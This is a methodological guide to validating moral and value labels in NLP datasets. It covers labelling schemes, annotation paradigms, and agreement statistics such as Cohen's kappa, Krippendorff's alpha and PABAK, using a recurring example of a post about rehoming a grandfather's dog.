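# How to validate value labels, value classifiers and pluralistic moral outputs

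## What value labels claim and what validating them means

Value labelling means tagging text with the names of human values, moral principles, rights or duties. Social scientists use the tags to study how people talk about right and wrong in politics and everyday life. Engineers tag social media posts or a language model's answers to find out what moral content the system passes on. The tags come from human annotators, from software, or from annotators who correct the software's suggestions. Validating them means gathering evidence that a tag stands for what its name suggests. This takes more work than checking whether a photograph shows a cat, because a value such as loyalty can't be observed directly in a sentence.

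A short post reads, "I promised my grandfather I'd look after his dog. Then it turned out I'm allergic, so I found the dog a new home." It rewords a scenario from MoralChoice, one of 16 datasets that *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) brings together. A value label on this post is a tag such as "loyalty" or "do your duty". A value classifier is a word list or a model that assigns such tags automatically. *MoVa*'s classifier prompts a general language model to judge every category of a framework at once. For the original scenario, the human label marks "do your duty" as relevant, but the classifier marks it as not relevant.

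If the poster asked a chatbot whether giving up the dog was wrong, a pluralistic answer might weigh a promise to family against the poster's health and the dog's chances of a good home, without deciding which matters most. Anyone checking that answer has to check each consideration and whether the answer leaves out a view that many people hold.

The mismatch over "do your duty" may be a mistake by the classifier, but we can't mark either label wrong until somebody settles what "relevant" means. It could mean that the post mentions a duty, that the poster broke one, or that finding a good home was a way of fulfilling it.

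### Three labelling schemes

Moral Foundations Theory, from social psychology, traces moral judgment to a small set of intuitions, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Annotators may label a text with several foundations or none. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) applies a revised version of the theory to 16,123 Reddit comments. The revision splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit). The corpus also has a category for "thin" morality, where somebody calls a person good or an act wrong without invoking any foundation. Its annotators used a definition of loyalty that covers cooperation within one's group and competition with outsiders, and that includes abandonment among the vices. An annotator labeling the dog post therefore has to decide whether a promise to one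 grandfather counts as group loyalty, and whether rehoming a dog counts as abandonment.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined basic values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and guide the life of a person or group. According to *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), the 1992 version of his theory derived ten values from a 56-item questionnaire that 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries filled in; a later refinement has 19. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. A checker can test for this pattern, but the theory is about people's motives, and whether sentences follow the same pattern is a separate empirical question. For the dog post, benevolence and personal security would be the obvious candidates.

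Other researchers don't use a fixed list. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ValuePrism, a dataset in which the language model GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that bear on each of 31,000 situations. The paper defines a value as a good or ideal that people pursue, a right as an entitlement or claim against others, and a duty as an obligation owed to others or to society. The dataset has 218,000 entries, including about 4,200 distinct values and 12,800 distinct duties. Kaleido, the model trained on this data, predicts whether a value is relevant to an act and, as a separate task, whether it supports or opposes the act. For lying to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the act, the friend's well-being supports it, and economic well-being is irrelevant. An open list can include "duty to keep a promise", which suits the dog post better than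 any of the five foundations. But no theory relates the entries to one another, so there are fewer predictions to check them against.

### The claims behind one label

Suppose an annotator tags the dog post "loyalty". At least six different statements could stand behind that one word.

| What the tag could assert | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The text expresses loyalty | Readings by people who know the definition and have the context |
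| The author holds loyalty as a value | The author's questionnaire answers, choices and stated reasons |
| Loyalty bears on the situation | Judgments of relevance, and of which way the value points |
| The annotator thinks loyalty should count here | The annotator's answer to exactly that question |
| Most people would agree | Answers from a sample of a named population |
| Loyalty really ought to count here | Argument from ethical premises |

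Even the claim about the text needs detailed rules. Trager and colleagues' coding manual counts a fan's vow that it is "[my team] forever", win or lose, as loyalty, although the vow contains no loyalty word. The phrase "fairly universal protocol" contains a fairness word but has nothing to do with fairness. The annotation guidelines for Schwartz values in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) specify that a sentence which violates a value still expresses it, and annotators record whether the stance is positive or negative in a separate step. Under that rule, the dog post expresses loyalty even if it describes a betrayal. Without the separate step, a reader of the dataset could not tell kept promises from broken ones. The value and stance labels also don't show whose loyalty is at issue, the poster's or the one the grandfather hoped for.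 *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) addresses this problem in news stories by attaching each value to a named actor.

Inferring an author's values from a text is riskier than labelling the text itself. Trager and colleagues give the example of a message calling everything that is going on with abortion reprehensible. If the author is a civil rights supporter, the message probably concerns equality; if the author is a conservative Christian, it perhaps concerns purity. Under the manual, annotators mark lower confidence when they infer intent. The manual also reports a 2021 study in which Kennedy and colleagues compared people's Facebook updates with their answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. People who cared more about care, fairness or purity used more words from the matching word lists, but there was no such link for authority or loyalty. Models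 that used all the words predicted people's concerns better, but the word-list result still gives little reason to take a loyalty word as a sign that the author values loyalty. Researchers who want to know an individual's priorities usually use other evidence. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) lists answers to value surveys and choices between competing alternatives, and proposes also asking people for their reasons. The dog's owner did make a choice, but because the owner was sneezing at the time, it is weak evidence of how that person ranks family and health in general.

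Someone can also think loyalty is relevant to the dog's fate without endorsing it as a reason to keep the dog. Sorensen and colleagues had one set of crowdworkers rate whether the values, rights and duties GPT-4 generated were relevant and well made, and asked a separate group of 613 annotators whether they agreed with each one. High ratings from the first group can't be used to estimate how much people agree.

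A label for what most people would agree with is a claim about a population, but datasets often contain only a guess at it. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Forbes, Hwang and colleagues had crowdworkers write 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. Workers then answered separate questions about each rule or the act in it: which moral foundations it touches, how good or bad the act is, whether it is legal, how much cultural pressure surrounds it, and what share of people would probably agree. Moral judgments and cultural pressure did not always match. Workers described some acts as morally charged but left to personal discretion, and others as morally neutral but under strong pressure. The agreement figure is each worker's estimate of what other people think, and the study was limited to English-speaking cultures in North America. Measuring actual agreement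 requires surveying people and deciding how to combine their answers. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an established sequence in which researchers identify the values relevant to a society, estimate what its members prioritise, and aggregate the results into one system for everybody. Its own method instead keeps separate value systems for separate groups, which preserves differences that a "most people" label would hide.

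*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) shows that labels for whether a feature is present can be a poor substitute for labels for whether a rule was broken. The researchers wrote simple rules for four settings, including a code for dogs in apartment buildings, and collected 20 answers per condition for each of 2,000 items in every setting. Some participants never saw the rule and only reported whether certain features were present, such as whether a dog was large. Others read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. Under the rules, any listed feature meant a violation, so the researchers converted the feature answers into verdicts and compared them with the direct judgments. The average gap ranged from about 10 percentage points for clothing and online comments to 20 for meals and dogs, and people reported features more readily than violations. The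 conversion alone does not explain the gap, because the participants who judged the rule also reported the feature itself less often for 11 of the 12 features. None of the features was a value, so the size of the gap for value labels is unknown, but it would still be rash to convert "loyalty present" labels into "somebody was disloyal" labels.

### Undefined terms in earlier research

Researchers have often left open which of these claims they were making. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) examined 92 papers on morality in natural language processing. Sixty-one of them (66.3%) did not define the moral terms they used. Forty-nine built on Moral Foundations Theory and six on Schwartz's values. Some used "morality", "value" and "moral foundation" as synonyms. One called Moral Foundations Theory an ethical framework, but it is a psychological theory that describes how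 people make moral judgments and offers no principles for judging well.

The review's more serious complaint is that several teams collected data on what people think and then trained models to judge what is morally right in new situations. The review includes *Social Chemistry 101* among these, although Forbes and colleagues present their work as descriptive ethics, the study of the moral views people hold. The objection rests on the distinction between "is" and "ought". If nine in ten people find it acceptable to rehome the dog, that does not show that it is acceptable. A defender could reply that the model only predicts opinions, which holds as long as users see the output as a prediction. However, a sentence like "it is unacceptable to injure a person" does not look like a prediction of opinion.

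Vida and colleagues recommended that researchers draw on ethical theories, name the ones they use, and keep to a consistent, defined vocabulary. The advice about vocabulary applies to everyone, but the advice about theory matters mainly to researchers who use labels to judge what is morally correct. A team that only wants to tag what a text expresses needs a good codebook more than an ethical theory.

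The review's search dates from January 2023, and the later evidence is mixed. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 78.2% defined what they measured. Of those definitions, 47.8% were of phenomena whose meaning is contested, often including alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend). Comparing the 78.2% with the earlier review's percentage does not show a trend, because most of the 445 benchmarks have nothing to do with morality. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) finds that morals and values are still often studied together, although they have separate origins. Values come from psychological frameworks and surveys, whereas morals encode a society's shared judgment of right and wrong.

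### Applying a codebook or reporting one's own view

A label also depends on what the annotators thought their job was. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to define that job. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines set out one view and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. This suits a social media company that needs its content policy applied the same way everywhere. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own views, so the dataset works like a very detailed opinion survey. This suits a researcher studying how views of hate speech differ. Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for questions about factual features.

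Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to answer whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the question about criteria with only a short definition. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the result was 0.20 for personal views, 0.78 with the guidelines and 0.15 in the control group. People asked to apply criteria without detailed guidelines seem to fall back on their own opinions. Guidelines can make people consistent, but the experiment did not test whether these guidelines describe hate speech well.

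Suppose two annotators disagree about loyalty in the dog post. In a prescriptive project, either one of them has misapplied the codebook or the codebook has a gap, and the team should find out which. In a descriptive project, the two may just see the post differently, and their disagreement is a finding unless one of them made a mistake. If the instructions were vague, or asked for both things at once, no one can tell afterwards whether the disagreement came from an error, a gap in the codebook or a difference in views. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets of their time have this problem.

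For their Reddit corpus, Trager and colleagues deliberately trained annotators for consistency while encouraging them not to set aside their own beliefs for the sake of agreement. Drilling annotators until they agree can inflate agreement by suppressing real variation in how people hear moral language, a danger that *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) also warns about. But combining the two aims means that a split vote on loyalty may reflect either a misread manual or a sincere difference. The confidence ratings and the annotators' background data, which the team shares on request, only partly help to tell these apart. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a more direct record for prescriptive work, in which annotators note the guideline behind each label. A later reader could then see, for example, that one annotator relied on the rule about family and another on the rule about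 abandonment.

Epstein and colleagues treat what a text expresses as partly dependent on the reader, so they would resist matching codebooks to that claim in the table and leaving personal answers for claims about what people endorse. In their data, all annotators found strong concern for others in a post saying that not every disability is visible, and none found tradition, but they split over humility. The researchers regard both readings as valid. A prescriptive team could remove the split by adding a line to the codebook. Its labels would then apply one definition of humility consistently, but they would not show how readers interpret the post.

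### Labelling as measurement

Loyalty in a text is an example of a construct, the thing a measurement should capture and that nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the difficulty by starting with something easy, a person's height. Each reading from a ruler is the true height plus an error:

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height $h$. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men by more, so averaging more profiles does not remove the error.

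Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when the same person or someone else repeats it. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading it as a measure of its construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to construct validity. An annotator who clicks the wrong box on the dog post adds a random error, which other annotators will outvote. A team that has learned to tag any mention of a grandfather as loyalty adds a systematic error, and hiring more people with the same training will not remove it. Loyalty, unlike height, has no more accurate instrument that can settle a disagreement, which makes it easy to treat the score as the construct itself. Jacobs and Wallach find this habit widespread in computing.

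Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from political science to the evaluation of generative AI. It divides measurement into four stages: defining the concept, building an instrument, applying it, and questioning the results. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, extend the framework to labelling.

Defining the concept means narrowing everything people call loyalty, such as loyalty to a country, a team or a friend, to one explicit definition with observable signs. Whoever writes the definition has to decide whether a promise to a single relative counts.

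The instrument is everything that turns the definition into labels, including the manual, the choice and training of annotators, and the rule for combining their answers. Trager and colleagues started with 27 undergraduates, trained them for two months and kept five. In their reported counts, a comment has a label if at least half of its annotators gave it. Two votes out of four would therefore be enough to label the dog post as loyalty, whereas a strict majority rule would require three.

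Moral language is rare, so when choosing comments to label, Trager and colleagues aimed to fill half of each topic group with comments that scored in the top 5% on an automatic measure of moral wording. This gives a classifier enough examples to learn from, but it also means that the share of loyalty comments in the corpus can't be used to estimate their share on Reddit.

Questioning the results means checking whether the labels behave as measurements of the defined concept should. This requires several kinds of evidence besides agreement. Wallach and colleagues insist on repeating these checks whenever the use changes. For example, a loyalty classifier that passed them on Reddit comments would need to be checked again on chatbot answers.

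They see the scheme's main benefit as separating arguments about the definition from arguments about the procedure. Somebody who considers a promise to a grandfather a prime example of loyalty disagrees with the definition, so retraining the annotators would not help. People with no technical background can join the argument about the definition on equal terms. In practice the stages overlap. Annotators who keep getting stuck on posts like the one about the dog have usually found a question the definition leaves open, and the team has to go back and clarify the definition.

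## Measuring how far annotators agree

Once a team has a definition and a manual, it usually gives the same posts to two or more people and counts how often their labels match. This count is easy to misread, mainly because most moral labels are rare. Two annotators who mark "no loyalty" on nearly every post will agree nearly all the time, even if they never pick the same post as an example of loyalty.

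### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement, written $p_o$, is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Cohen's kappa sets it against $p_e$, the agreement they would reach by handing out labels at random, each at their own usual rate:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here $p_{1c}$ is the share of items that the first annotator puts in category $c$. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a common rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

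Fleiss' kappa does the same job for a larger group. If $n$ annotators label every item, and $n_{ic}$ of them put item $i$ in category $c$, the agreement on that item is the share of annotator pairs who match:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)$$

If three of four annotators tag the dog post "loyalty", three of the six pairs of annotators agree, so $P_i$ is 0.5. The average of $P_i$ over all items replaces $p_o$, and $p_e$ becomes the sum of the squared category shares in all annotators' pooled labels.

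Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between labels that different people gave the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance expected if the same labels were assigned at random. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 or 1; for ratings, it can be the squared difference. A negative alpha means more disagreement than chance would produce (*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, 2025). Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which *Rating Roulette* (2025) counts among its main advantages.

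The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, PABAK, ignores how often annotators actually used each label. It assumes that chance would spread labels evenly over the $k$ categories:

$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{k\,p_o - 1}{k - 1}$$

For yes/no labels this comes to $2p_o - 1$. PABAK is therefore raw agreement on a stretched scale and contains nothing that $p_o$ doesn't.

Weighted kappa is for graded labels, where a near miss should cost less than a wild one:

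$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the observed share of items that one annotator scored $i$ and the other $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. With these quadratic weights on a five-point scale, a one-step disagreement counts one-sixteenth as much as a four-step one.

### Two samples with the same raw agreement

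Suppose two annotators answer yes or no to "does this post make a moral judgment?" for two samples of 100 posts each. In the first sample, nearly every post does, perhaps because the posts come from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In the second, about half do. In each sample, the annotators disagree on ten posts, and each annotator says yes to five of those.

| | Mostly yes | Half yes |
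|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 90 | 45 |
| Both say no | 0 | 45 |
| They split | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of yes answers the other annotator matched | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Share of no answers the other annotator matched | 0 | 0.90 |

In the first sample each annotator says yes to 95 posts, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, slightly more than they achieved. Whenever one annotator said no, the other said yes, which can't be seen from raw agreement or PABAK. Kappa doesn't show that the two gave 90 posts the same label, or whether they can't recognise a post without moral judgment or simply saw too few of them to show that they can. The arithmetic is the same for a rare label such as loyalty, with yes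 and no swapped.

The 0.80 in the second sample depends as much on the sample as on the annotators. Suppose two annotators each label 95% of loyal posts and 95% of other posts correctly, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the posts express loyalty, but 0.14 if only one in a hundred does, even though their accuracy is the same.

The low kappa partly reflects real errors in tagging the rare label, although researchers often treat it as an artefact and call this the prevalence problem. When one post in a hundred is loyal, only about one in six of these annotators' "loyalty" tags is correct, because false alarms from the other 99 posts outnumber the correct tags. Somebody who wants to know whether a randomly chosen post has the right label can rely on the raw agreement, but somebody who wants to collect loyal posts or train a classifier on them has reason to take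 the low kappa seriously.

*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) treats a low kappa as an artefact of skewed ratings. Three annotators rated conversation snippets for qualities such as realism, and most of their ratings were 4 or 5. Fleiss' kappa was very low, but a version of PABAK for graded scales was between 0.787 and 0.917, which the paper interprets as robust agreement that supports the validity of its evaluation. The annotators did give similar ratings, but there were too few low ratings to show whether they would have agreed on which snippets were unrealistic.

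Kappa can stay high on a skewed sample if annotators reliably spot the rare cases. In *MAVEN*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) scored news and social media items with images on six values, from −2 (strongly violates the value) to +2 (strongly supports it). When they ran the model GLM-4.5V three times on the same items, democracy had the highest exact agreement of the six values, 0.805, but the lowest weighted kappa, 0.432. They attribute the gap to the lopsided distribution of democracy scores. Yet eight trained people who scored 600 of the items reached exact agreement of 0.955 on democracy and a weighted kappa of 0.882.

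### Matching the statistic to the label

For a single yes/no label, Cohen's kappa suits two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa suits a larger group if every item has the same number of labels. Papers should report the number of yes answers with either kappa. PABAK adds little if a paper already reports raw agreement.

If annotators choose one value out of many, the same statistics apply, but a single figure doesn't show which values they confuse. It also gives the same weight to confusing benevolence with universalism, its neighbour on Schwartz's circle, as to confusing benevolence with power, which is on the opposite side. A table of who chose what is more informative.

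When a text can have several labels at once, as in the moral foundations corpora, each label becomes a separate yes/no question with its own kappa. For one overall figure, a team can use alpha with a distance between sets, so that "loyalty and care" against "loyalty" counts as a partial match. Agreement is harder to measure when annotators write their own labels, because one annotator's "keeping promises" and another's "honouring commitments" look like a disagreement. ValuePrism avoided this problem by having people rate entries that GPT-4 had written.

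Weighted kappa suits graded labels from two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, with an ordinal or interval distance, suits graded labels when there are more than two annotators or some labels are missing.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

After choosing a statistic, a team still has to decide what counts as a match. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognise which of Schwartz's ten values a short Russian text expresses. Two models chose the reference label for each of 1,000 texts. Twelve people then labelled the texts using a guide with definitions and examples, with two of them independently picking one value for each text. The resulting 2,000 judgments yield four different headline figures.

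| What counts as a match | Result | If people picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the two humans chose the reference label | 95.0% | 19% |
| A single human judgment matched the reference label | 78.1% | 10% |
| The two humans chose the same value | 62.4% | 10% |
| Both humans chose the reference label | 61.1% | 1% |

Both annotators agreed with the reference on 611 texts, one did on 339, and neither did on 50. The annotators agreed with each other on 624 texts, so on 13 they must have agreed with each other but not with the reference. All four percentages are correct, but 95.0% comes from a very lenient rule, which counts a text as supported even if one annotator rejects its label. Adding annotators can only raise that figure, and can only lower the share of texts that every annotator supports. Correcting for chance helps with the other two percentages, giving a kappa of 0.756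 for single judgments against the reference and 0.582 between the two annotators.

All four figures also come from unusually clear texts. Chetvergov and colleagues began with 70,649 texts and had the second model check 43,165 of them. They kept the 14,516 on which the two models agreed, then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value, capping the number from any one source. The second model could also answer "none", an option the humans didn't have, and did so for 12% to 31% of the texts it checked, depending on the value. Agreement on ordinary Russian posts would probably be lower.

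The study's main results also depend on the scoring rule. Across 20 model runs, the first choice matched the reference 68.3% of the time, and one of the first three choices matched it 89.2% of the time. The models labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence but made the reverse mistake on only 2.9%, a difference that an overall score would hide. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched the reference on 85.9% of texts, more often than the human annotators did. But the reference also came from models, so this doesn't show that Gemma-4-26B recognises values better than the annotators do.

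Rules for combining votes have a similar effect on the datasets that others reuse. The *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, by Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020), requires only half the votes for a label, as the Reddit corpus does. Most of its tweets about the 2016 US election had four annotators. The election tweets have 2,979 moral labels that rest on an even number of votes, and 60.7% of these were ties, so a strict majority rule would delete about 1,800 labels. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) used a looser rule when it trained a classifier on the Twitter and Reddit corpora, and counted a foundation as present if a single annotator had marked it.

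### Agreement in published datasets

Published agreement figures for moral and value labels range from below zero to nearly 0.9. Many of the lower figures come from the Twitter corpus, for which Hoover and colleagues trained 13 undergraduates in repeated sessions and had at least three of them label each of 35,108 tweets about seven topics. Each foundation had separate labels for its virtue and its vice. For images, *MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) reports alpha per foundation from 200 pictures with three annotators each. The first column of figures below comes from *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026), which reanalysed the Twitter labels and counted virtue and vice together.

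| Foundation | Share of Twitter annotations that mark it | Kappa for the virtue, by tweet topic | PABAK for the virtue, by tweet topic | Alpha on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20% | 0.10 to 0.42 | 0.64 to 0.97 | 0.417 |
| Fairness | 19% | 0.03 to 0.53 | 0.67 to 0.94 | 0.184 |
| Loyalty | 14% | 0.11 to 0.64 | 0.77 to 0.90 | 0.293 |
| Authority | 14% | −0.10 to 0.54 | 0.57 to 0.90 | 0.217 |
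| Purity | 9% | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.76 to 0.98 | 0.397 |

The ranges cover six of the seven topics. They leave out Hurricane Sandy because its column in the original table of agreement scores is identical to the column for all tweets. At least one of the two columns is presumably a copying error, so neither is safe to quote.

Prevalence explains a good part of the Twitter figures. Among 4,961 tweets collected for hate speech research, only 11 received the care label. Kappa for care was 0.10, while PABAK was 0.97, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 98.5%. Hoover and colleagues conclude from the adjusted figures that agreement was reasonably high. *Mformer* describes the PABAK values in both the Twitter and Reddit corpora as only medium and attributes this to the subjectivity of the task.

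Prevalence can't explain the low kappa for other labels. Among tweets about All Lives Matter, 1,744 of 4,424 counted as nonmoral, so neither answer was rare. But kappa for the nonmoral label was 0.02 and PABAK was 0.16, so the annotators barely agreed on whether these tweets had any moral content.

At the upper end, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) report an alpha of 0.85 in *Value Imprint*, an audit of the values in conversations that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. After several rounds of discussion and practice coding, five researchers independently coded the same 200 items using a list of values drawn up for the project. Each item got one label from seven categories. Two of those categories, "information seeking" and "wisdom/knowledge", made up 68% of the full set of 6,501 items. It is probably easier to judge whether somebody is looking for information than whether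 a tweet about a protest expresses betrayal. The 0.85 shows that people who had worked through the categories together could agree on how to apply them, but it gives little indication of how newcomers would do with the same codebook.

Zhao and colleagues report similarly high figures, with Fleiss' kappa between 0.757 and 0.878 for their six values. They tested agreement on 600 items from a benchmark that the same annotators had already reviewed in full, settling disagreements by discussion. The annotators scored independently the second time, but some may have remembered the group's decisions.

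These examples suggest that training raises agreement, as does Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hate speech guidelines. However, *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives*, which reports six studies of moral coding, found that more detailed training hardly changed reliability. Simple training worked acceptably when coders treated moral foundations as quick, spontaneous intuitions. Hours of instruction may matter less than whether the annotators have argued over the same borderline cases. Like the Reddit team, the Twitter team chose not to train its annotators to agree, so its low agreement figures are partly deliberate.

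Agreement also depends on the question and the material. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) asked annotators two questions about the same texts on the "canceling" of people. Alpha was 0.501 for the stance a text took and only 0.222 for whether it was acceptable. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* found high kappas for about half of its topics and suggests that these were those with openly moral content.

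In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), agreement was highest for the moral foundation of care, both between pairs of human annotators (kappa 0.90) and among five language models (alpha 0.72). Purity was among the bottom three for both. Agreement on the *MoralCLIP* images was also highest for care, but purity was a close second, perhaps because filth and decay are easier to recognise in a photograph than in a sentence.

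The studies that reported 0.85 and 0.184 differ in training, number of options, material and the mix of labels. Nobody has varied all these factors within one experiment, so the two figures can't be used to rank annotators or codebooks.

### What to report

An overall agreement figure for a set of labels is little use to a reader who needs only one of them, such as loyalty. For each label, a paper should report raw agreement, a chance-corrected statistic and the number of items that received the label. Reporting the four cells of each label's yes/no table is even better, because readers can use them to calculate every two-annotator yes/no statistic in this section.

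*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which is about grading language models' answers, is a good example of how to report agreement. Alpha for one annotator's grade was 0.571 (95% interval 0.535 to 0.604), below the level that Krippendorff treats as reliable. Its analyses use averages over several annotators, so it also reports the reliability of those averages, 0.802. For a yes/no question that annotators answered "yes" only 11.8% of the time, it reports both kappa (0.411) and Gwet's AC1 (0.846), which depends less on prevalence. It also recalculates alpha with each annotator left out in turn. The result stays between 0.554 and 0.581, so no single annotator is responsible for the low figure.

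Intervals matter most when labels are rare or samples are small. *MoralCLIP* reports an alpha of 0.184 ± 0.145 for fairness, which is compatible with almost no agreement. Yet annotators reached a consensus on fairness for 94.6% of the images, the highest share for any foundation. Condez and colleagues cite the high consensus as evidence that their image classifier picks up genuine moral patterns. But the classifier's kappa against the human majority was 0.024 for authority, even though 83.7% of images had a consensus on that foundation.

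Readers also need to know how many people labelled the data and whom the team left out. Condez and colleagues dropped one of their twelve annotators for giving nearly the same answer throughout, which left one batch of 50 images with two annotators. They report the reason and the measured variation, and could have added alpha with that person included. The number of annotators for the Twitter corpus is uncertain, since the original paper lists 13 and Ren and colleagues count 23. Ren and colleagues also found that some groups of annotators had no tweets in common, so no score can directly measure agreement between members of different groups.

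If a team discusses disagreements and then changes labels, it should calculate agreement using the labels from before the discussion. Agreement calculated afterwards mostly reflects how well the group negotiates.

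## Why high agreement does not show that a label measures a value

*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) reports a hate speech dataset for which two people tagged Portuguese tweets with moral foundations. Their kappa for loyalty was above 0.80, well above the loyalty kappas in the older Twitter corpus. In that older corpus, Ren and colleagues found noticeably lower alphas for loyalty, authority and purity than for care and fairness. The higher agreement in *MFTCXplain* does not show that its labels measure loyalty better.

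When two people label the same tweets for loyalty, high agreement does not show that their labels measure loyalty. If their labels match far more often than chance would produce, something must have led them to the same answers. That could be the loyalty in the tweets, but something else the annotators have in common could also make their labels match.

A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose annotator $j$ gives text $i$ a loyalty score made up of three unrelated parts:

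$$x_{ij} = c_i + z_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $c_i$ is the loyalty the text expresses, $z_i$ is anything else that moves all annotators in the same direction, such as a word or a topic, and $e_{ij}$ is an individual slip. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, use a similar split for scores that software computes from text. The correlation between two annotators, and the correlation between one annotator's scores and loyalty itself, are

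$$r_{\text{agree}} = \frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_z^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_z^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad r_{\text{loyalty}} = \frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_z^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

If loyalty accounts for 20% of the variance in each annotator's labels, another factor the annotators share for 70%, and individual errors for 10%, the annotators correlate at 0.90 with each other but only at 0.45 with loyalty. If loyalty instead accounts for 70% and the other shared factor for 20%, the annotators still correlate at 0.90 with each other, but each correlates at 0.84 with loyalty.

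### Other reasons why annotators agree

Annotators may agree because they all misread the question in the same way. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to judge excuses. In one item, a driver who is asked, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" answers that the car is stolen. Three people and seven models all rejected the excuse. They also had to classify it as impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. Two of the three people chose "irrelevant", since stealing a car has no bearing on whether the driver owes the toll. All seven models chose "morally wrong", but they seem to have judged the theft instead of the excuse. Human annotators could make a similar mistake with the post about the grandfather's dog. If they all take loyalty to mean keeping one's word, they will all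 tag the post, even if the manual defines loyalty as something owed to a group.

High agreement can also come from a shared surface cue. Li and colleagues computed a gratitude score for Reddit comments in eight slightly different ways. On 2,000 comments, the eight versions had a reliability of 0.85. But one error they highlight is an insult beginning "Yeah thank you", which scored as gratitude. Versions that all rely on the word "thank" will agree about such a comment. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers, three of whom described human annotators also using rules of thumb, such as going by keywords without reading carefully. For loyalty, the keyword might be "family" or "team".

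Training can also raise agreement without improving the labels. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) hired two groups of four people to tag news comments for qualities such as compassion and moral outrage. For ten weeks, each group met weekly with a researcher, who showed them their agreement results and discussed difficult comments. A group that worked quickly and had good agreement scores got a raise from $15 to $18 an hour. Alpha for moral outrage was 0.532, compared with 0.300 for crowdworkers who had labelled an earlier dataset without feedback. The groups may have come to understand moral outrage better, or they may have settled on a convention for labelling it. Alpha would rise either way, and Schmer-Galunder and colleagues accept that it doesn't reflect the quality of the labels. Comparing two groups trained separately would help distinguish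 these explanations, because conventions specific to each group should produce more agreement within groups than between them. The loyalty kappa above 0.80 was also measured after a round of discussion that had raised the scores.

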